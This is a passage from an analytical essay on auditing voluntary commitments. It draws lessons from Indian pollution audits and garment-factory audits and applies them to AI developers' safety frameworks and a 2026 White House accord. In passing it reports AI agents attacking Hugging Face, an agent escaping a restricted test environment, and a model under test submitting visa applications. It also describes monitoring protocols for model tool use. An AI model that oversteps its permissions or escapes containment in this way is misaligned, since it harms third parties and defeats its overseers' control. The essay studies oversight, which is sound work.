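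The average reduction in pollution also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had records of breaking the rules. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

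The law required these audits, so not all of the results carry over to voluntary commitments. The effect on auditors probably carries over best. An industry association could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests without a new law. But someone would need authority to make companies accept the arrangement. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the changes and its staff joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

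The effect on pollution is harder to reproduce. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10 per cent of the plants. A voluntary scheme would need customers, investors or insurers to impose comparable losses. Companies could also leave once the audits became honest. Even in Gujarat, roughly 30 per cent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some said they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits.

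### Why doubling inspections achieved so little

At the same time, the same team tested more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which roughly doubled how often inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants. This brought the rate closer to what the law required, as Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains, but compliance rose only slightly.

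The likely reason is that the trial assigned the extra visits at random. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only ones likely to face a severe penalty. For a plant slightly over the limit, an extra inspection raised the chance of a closure threat or a power cut by less than 10 percentage points. The trial therefore raised *d* mostly for plants that had little to lose from detection.

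Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the trial and estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator still had poor information about plants, and the researchers expect better monitoring to reduce pollution further.

Random assignment of auditors worked well because plants that wanted lenient reports could no longer choose who audited them. Random assignment of inspections, however, took discretion away from a regulator that had some idea where the worst pollution was. A scheme for checking voluntary commitments could assign auditors at random and still let the inspecting body decide where to look hardest. Some random checks would still help catch companies that nobody suspects.

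### Audits of factories that supply global brands

Many clothing, electronics and toy brands require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The brands write these codes into their contracts, but no law requires them to have one. They usually hire private auditing companies to check the factories.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing companies carried them out between 2004 and 2009 and shared the data on condition of anonymity. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

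| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the brand | −0.6 |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | almost +0.5 |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so training in how to audit seems to matter more than general education. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

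If conditions in the factory and false alarms stay the same, *d* changes in proportion to the number of violations recorded. When the supplier pays, auditors record about 8 per cent fewer violations, which would lower a *d* of 0.50 to 0.46. A returning auditor records 4 per cent fewer, which would lower the same *d* to 0.48. But nobody inspected these factories a second time to find out which reports were right. Better-trained teams could have recorded more violations because they missed fewer (a higher *d*) or because they reported more that weren't there (a higher *f*). Training in how to detect falsified payrolls, for example, seems more likely to raise *d* than *f*.

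The effect of who pays is small compared with the change in Gujarat, where auditors under the new system reported more than twice as many readings over the limit. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid may have had little freedom to look for a lenient auditor. If so, changing who pays is not enough when the audited company can still choose the auditor.

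Repeat audits also recorded fewer violations, with an average of 2.8 fewer in a factory's fourth audit than in its first. Some factories probably improved, but others may have learned what auditors look for. In a separate paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) find that suppliers improve more when outsiders are more likely to expose bad conditions and when their buyers are more sensitive to exposure. Highly trained auditors and a cooperative approach are also associated with greater improvement.

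### Factories that passed before disaster struck

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed about 260 people. A few weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. A local subcontractor had done the audit, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* by ECCHR, a human rights group that works with survivors and the families of the dead.

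Accounts conflict on whether the auditors visited the Pakistani factory before it burned. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) mentions reports that they had never been to the building, but a press article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes a visit by two inspectors. The article also says that the building had barred windows and only one open exit during the fire. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* adds that the auditor had overlooked the need for a working fire alarm and enough emergency exits.

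RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard during the audit but apparently no longer did at the time of the fire. Managers could have locked doors after the audit, but a shortage of exits is unlikely to have developed in a few weeks. If RINA is right, conditions became so dangerous so quickly that the certificate was of little use. ECCHR notes that factory owners often know the date of an audit in advance, which gives them time to prepare.

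In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed at least 112 workers. The following April, the Rana Plaza building, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Auditors had assessed factories at both sites and declared them safe, according to a report by Kelly and colleagues for the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group.

These cases show that an audit can miss fatal dangers, but we can't estimate the average value of *d* from them. Auditors may have found similar dangers in other factories, whose owners then fixed them. The auditing industry keeps most of its reports secret, so outsiders can't compare the number of successes with the number of failures.

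The auditors also had little to lose by being wrong. ECCHR argues that certificates create a lot of trust but expose their issuers to almost no legal risk. After the Karachi fire, the body that oversees SA8000 temporarily stopped issuing certificates in Pakistan and arranged unannounced fire inspections. RINA took part in months of mediation but refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors earned less if their reports were inaccurate, even if nobody was hurt.

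### A binding agreement in Bangladesh

After the Rana Plaza collapse put clothing brands under intense public pressure, many signed the Bangladesh Accord. Joining was voluntary, but the agreement was legally binding on brands that joined. Short and colleagues recount that the brands agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers' factories. Brands therefore helped pay for repairs, whereas under an ordinary code of conduct a supplier that admitted a fault usually had to fix it at its own expense.

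Nearly 200 brands signed a three-year extension in 2018. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* reports that inspectors found more than 140,000 safety violations at over 1,600 factories, and that the factories have since eliminated most of them. That is almost 90 per factory, which is not comparable with the average of 6.5 in ordinary audits because the inspectors were looking for different things and the total covers several years. Still, it suggests that *d* for structural and fire hazards had been low, since many of these factories had supplied international brands for years.

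The Worker Rights Consortium campaigns for agreements like the Accord, and its figures do not measure how many accidents the Accord prevented. But a repaired fire escape is better evidence than a certificate, because the repair removes a danger whether or not anyone rewards the factory for it.

Higher standards may also have reduced employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares the Bangladeshi garment industry with an estimate of how it would have developed without the Rana Plaza disaster. The industry had 33.3 per cent fewer factories than estimated by 2016, and 28.3 per cent fewer workers by 2017. These figures cover the whole reaction to the disaster, including a second safety agreement, so they do not isolate the effect of the Accord. Some of the factories that closed may have been too dangerous to repair. Still, when detection improves, a company that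 cannot afford to comply may shut down or leave the scheme.

### Auditors who don't know the business

The main objection to independent auditors is that they may know too little about the company. An auditor that has worked with a client for years knows where its records are and which explanations make sense. A newcomer might miss a well-hidden breach, which lowers *d*, or mistake an unusual but harmless practice for a breach, which raises *f*. Familiarity also saves money. Several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back to a factory could speed up the audit.

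Among suppliers, audit teams with a returning auditor recorded fewer violations, which suggests that familiarity does more harm than good. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time or become too friendly with managers. Teams with more auditing experience and training recorded more violations, so expertise in auditing seems to be more valuable than knowledge of a particular client. In *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the same three researchers conclude that their findings support rotating auditors and not letting organisations pay for their own audits.

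But rotating auditors is not enough on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row at each plant, but the plant could then hire another lenient auditor.

The Gujarat experiment only partly answers the objection. Auditors could report accurately on plants they had never seen before because the test was simple and standardised. Judging whether an AI developer has tested a model properly requires much more knowledge of the company. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex fields, such as financial accounting, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. The auditor would then have time to learn the business but would still not depend on the company for its fee or next contract.

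Long assignments would also give auditors and managers more time to become friendly, so repeat checks by someone else would remain important. Duflo and colleagues warn that even the people doing these checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Where few organisations have the necessary expertise, it may be hard to find a second team that doesn't already work with the first.

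## AI safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. Some of these promises now depend on how careful a developer believes its rivals are, which is even harder to check.

### The promises made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen companies signed at first. More had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

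Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as listed in the policy database AGORA, companies are to manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it with outsiders. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

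Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had no monitor and no penalties. Four leading developers had made a similar promise at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, when they agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by late 2025. Ten were among the 16 original Seoul signatories, so six signatories were still missing from the list months after the deadline.

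### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

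For cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to do this. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI was already tightening security because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm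 within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, they are supposed to pause the activity.

This monitoring takes OpenAI roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rival could save that computing power by skipping the monitoring, and its customers would not notice.

The company also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold's requirements could conclude that its model fell just short. Even a real pause is hard for outsiders to interpret. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

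### Clauses about less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision at the time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend the framework, so the provision may change.

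Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, has a similar rule. When deciding whether to release a model that could help attackers, Google may consider the protections on other public models. If those models are just as capable and have few protections, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept its security for model weights as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models elsewhere. The rule does not require Google to announce that it relied on either comparison.

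The 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched what a rival had already released might not meet them, no matter how dangerous both models were.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

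Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models could automate AI research should protect them against even the best-funded states. But it says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

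Anthropic still promises, in two cases, to delay models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

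These promises do not cover the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

| | When the clause applies | Effect | If the company can't tell what its rivals are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Its requirements stay as they are |
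| Google, 2026 | Similar models have weaker or equal protections | Google may accept its own risk or security more easily | Google has to judge its model without the comparison |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals are clearly careful | Anthropic must delay if its protections fall short | It has no duty to delay |

The last column matters because companies usually know little about their rivals. When OpenAI lacks this information, its clause requires it to keep its safeguards in place. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the same situation, which a single secretive competitor may be enough to create. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies.

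OpenAI's clause also depends on protections that rivals can partly observe, since anyone can try to break them on a released model. Anthropic has to judge models that its rivals have not released. Google can test another company's public model, but it cannot easily find out how well that company guards the weights.

### When a company is wrong about its rivals

A company can loosen its safeguards because it wrongly believes that a rival's are weaker. Suppose five developers have equally strong safeguards, and each will loosen its own if it concludes that any rival's are weaker. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reaching this conclusion about any one rival, which is the false alarm rate, *f*, from the earlier models.

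A developer with four rivals then has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 per cent chance of loosening its safeguards by mistake. The five developers make 20 of these judgements between them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer loosens its safeguards is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

After the first mistake, the other four developers do have a less careful rival, and their own clauses allow them to respond. Better detection makes this worse, because they find out sooner. The threat of detection could not have deterred the first company, because it did not mean to cheat.

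OpenAI's four conditions reduce the danger. Rigorous confirmation lowers *f*, and if *f* is 1 per cent instead of 5, the chance that at least one of the five makes a mistake falls from 64 to 18 per cent. A public announcement lets the accused rival produce evidence that its safeguards are sound, although it also tells everyone else that OpenAI has loosened its own. A company that must stay more protective than the rival it is reacting to can't lower its safeguards all the way to that rival's level.

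Self-interest may contribute to these errors. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to believe that its competitors are careless about safety, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. If a rival falsely claimed that it was about to catch up and Anthropic believed the claim, Anthropic would no longer have to delay as the leader.

Anthropic has added some checks on its own judgement. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers already impose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those developers and explain how it affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

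Anthropic has also promised to publish its analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using an internal model much riskier than any it has publicly assessed. This helps with the problem of hidden models, which in Fudenberg and Koh's work can make a slower pace impossible to sustain. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that the model is that risky.

About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not cover the results, so it could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's audits, which checked management systems but not emissions. Outside experts must also review a risk report in full if it covers one of the most advanced models and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request an outside review of other reports too, but Anthropic may keep that review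 private. The experts can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, although Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval.

### The case against stopping alone

If a careful company stops, a careless one may take the lead. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are equally likely to build a very powerful system first. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if A is first and 20 per cent if B or C is. The overall risk is (5 + 20 + 20)/3 = 15 per cent. If A stops, B or C will be first, and the risk rises to 20 per cent.

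Now suppose A can keep up only by weakening its safeguards, which raises its own chance of disaster to 10 per cent. The overall risk is then (10 + 20 + 20)/3, or about 17 per cent, still lower than if A had stopped. A would also keep its influence over laws and industry standards, and could continue its safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive made this kind of argument to *TIME*, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

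Conditional promises can also give rivals a reason to behave well, as in the earlier game where each developer tests in full only as long as the other does. Anthropic has partly adopted such a rule. It promises to match careful competitors, and to make a significant effort to adopt any better protection a competitor has introduced if it can do so at a similar or lower cost.

But in the example with three developers, B and C might respond to A's weaker safeguards by weakening their own. If that raises their chance of disaster to 25 per cent, the overall risk is (10 + 25 + 25)/3 = 20 per cent, no better than if A had stopped. The argument also depends on A being right that it is the careful one. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them do, they will all keep going.

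The argument is stronger for the risk that people will misuse a model than for the risk that the model itself will misbehave. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, Google's extra protection may prevent little harm. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes inside Google is an additional danger, however careless other companies are. Google seems to recognise this, since it lists rivals' protections as a factor when judging the risk of misuse but not the risk of misbehaviour. However, its rule on matching others' security applies to both.

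Some measures are also so expensive that no company may want to take them alone. For models that could automate AI research, Google recommends much stronger security than for other dangerous models, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. Google is right that thieves could otherwise steal a similar model from another developer. But if every developer waits for the others, none will adopt the stronger security.

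*The Voluntary Brake*, a critical essay on Anthropic's new policy, objects that a voluntary commitment restrains a company only while the company consents. This was also true of the old policy, which Anthropic could rewrite. The old policy still had a practical advantage, because outsiders could say that Anthropic had broken it without first establishing what every other company was doing.

### Late reports and poor grades

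Companies have also been slow to take safety steps that their rivals' conduct did not prevent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only weeks later. Anyone could see that the report was missing, but even certain detection does little to deter such delays if a company loses almost nothing when people find out.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks experts to grade leading developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies received an overall grade above C+. None received a grade above D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The experts relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a low grade, like a low score for the White House commitments, can reflect poor disclosure as well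 as poor practice.

OpenAI's April 2025 update weakened another promise. According to Fortune, critics objected that the update made it voluntary instead of mandatory to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI made this change openly. A company that revises a promise before breaking it hasn't violated it, so a record of violations would miss much of the weakening in commitments.

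### Evidence against a simple race to the bottom

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 suggests that competition alone does not decide how careful companies are. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

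OpenAI went further in September and paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

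A cancelled release is much better evidence of compliance than a published framework, because the company gives up sales. The lost sales were limited in this case, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI may also have had reasons to cancel the release other than its promises. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Employees know much more than customers about how a company treats safety, so the threat of losing them can influence the company even when public pressure does not.

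A shortage of computing power may have reduced what OpenAI stood to lose by slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

Developers have also copied one another's safety practices. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and Google became the third leading company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The same analysis finds that Google's latest version is better overall than the previous one. It sets a higher security standard and adds lower thresholds, so Google has to act on some risks earlier. But Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.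 GovAI adds that the early frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

By the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had a clause in their safety frameworks that made commitments depend on what rivals do. The companies' frameworks are becoming more alike, which may raise the weakest standards but also make the strongest promises more conditional.

### Calls to slow down together

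If no company wants to slow down alone, they could all slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option to pause AI development. Days later OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow it down, according to The Decoder. Both companies were worried about AI systems that help to build their successors, Gizmodo reports. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, supporting tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

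By September, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

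On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing at random among ten. A shared measure would make it easier to say what an agreement requires, but developers could keep a model secret or test a weaker version. Training can also make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its perplexity, so a company might stay within an agreed limit while its models became more dangerous.

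Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. If no one checked, each company would again have to guess whether its rivals were keeping to the limit. Publishing scores without agreeing on a limit would reveal who was ahead, which can intensify a close race.

An agreement could also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for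 one.

The subscribers' suspicion is understandable, because a joint slowdown works in much the same way as a cartel. Like the companies in Green and Porter's model, developers that slowed AI development together would have to limit what they produce, watch for cheating and punish it. Customers might get worse products for the same price, and a court could not easily tell whether the companies were trying to protect the public or their profits.

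Even if the suit fails, the legal risk could discourage companies from sharing the information they would need to slow down together. It could also make it harder to punish violators, as it did for the chemical industry's trade association. Companies face less legal risk if a government asks all of them for the same safety measures, as the White House did in its accord later that month.

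## The 2026 White House accord and its outside auditors

The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no monitor. A new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, requires each company to bring in an outside auditor. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term that day, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

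Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this time, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea and circulated a draft beforehand, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials helped shape it. The companies therefore largely wrote their own rules. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework," according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

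The document is less than 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
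3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are working as intended;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord contains no penalty for breaking any of these promises, although Trump called it "morally binding."

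The accord originally contained no dates either. On 3 December, the six companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
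| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have met the deadline for hiring one, even if the audit takes three years. The schedule also lets companies hire their auditors a month before they have any standards to audit, and the first board reviews may take place before an auditor has examined anything.

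### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it too, since the accord provides no other source of money. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories they inspected missed most violations. Their reports became much more accurate when researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The accord includes none of these safeguards, although the companies could still add them.

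The small number of signatories makes the problem worse. If all six spent the same amount on audits, an auditor that lost one client by being strict would lose access to a sixth of the work under the accord. Its strictness might also discourage the other five from hiring it.

Avani Desai, head of the assurance firm Schellman, criticises other parts of the design (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then certify that they work. Two developers could also both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

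Schellman sells AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if the accord required accredited auditors. But anyone can check Desai's main point by reading the accord, and some of her proposals would also constrain firms like hers. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they begin, and submit to independent reviews of their work. Disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest that mattered most in Gujarat, where everyone already knew that the factories were paying their auditors.

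Finding suitable auditors may also be difficult. Desai points out that people who test models understand how the models behave and how someone might attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records. Neither is enough for the whole job. The accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator," so the company could choose whichever is less likely to find its weaknesses.

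### What the auditor sees and who gets the results

Auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended," but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer's standard is to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it does so without asking whether that is enough. The audits of chemical companies had a similar weakness. How much this limits the accord's audits will depend largely on how demanding the minimum standards in January are.

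None of the four commitments gives the auditor a right to see particular records, use unreleased models or interview staff. A developer could therefore limit the audit to its public products, although some of the greatest dangers come from models that only its own staff use. Desai warns that if an audit does not cover major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for a judgement on the whole system.

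The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. This could help if senior managers have kept bad news from the directors. But the four commitments do not require the company to send the report to the government, show it to rivals or publish it, so an audit may do little to solve the audience problem or the rival problem.

The earlier model of detection shows how much publication matters. In its example without a fine, keeping a promise is worthwhile only if the audience has at least a one in three chance of learning about a breach. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of breaches, but companies publish only a quarter of the bad reports. The audience then learns of 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent of breaches, and companies do better by cheating. They would have to publish at least 42 per cent of the bad reports to make compliance worthwhile.

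Publishing an audit in full would carry the security risks that companies raised about the 2023 commitments. But a short public statement could name the auditor, describe what it examined and what it could not, and give its main findings without telling an attacker how to get in. The government has also preferred secrecy in a related scheme, and in August had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

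### What happens after a bad report

The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not require it to delay a model or tell anyone outside the company in the meantime. If the company disagrees with the auditor, the accord offers no way to settle the dispute, and the company can look for a different auditor the following year.

The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish companies that failed to comply. He called the audit the strongest part of the accord but said it would not stop incidents such as models hacking other companies.

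The task force has sounded tougher. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The government may find ways to pressure a company that ignores it, but the accord provides none.

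Courts can also impose penalties. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November California sued the company over the same attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lawsuits like these mainly deter breaches that cause visible harm. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, anyone who wanted to sue would find it hard. The threat of lawsuits could even make audits worse, because a company might prefer a narrow audit to a thorough one that a plaintiff could use as evidence.

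### The case for starting with a voluntary accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The vice president also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

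Speed is the best argument for this approach. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The accord should bring auditors into six leading companies within about three months of the signing. Even from an incomplete first audit, companies and auditors could learn which records they need and which tests are worth repeating, and lawmakers could use that experience to write better rules.

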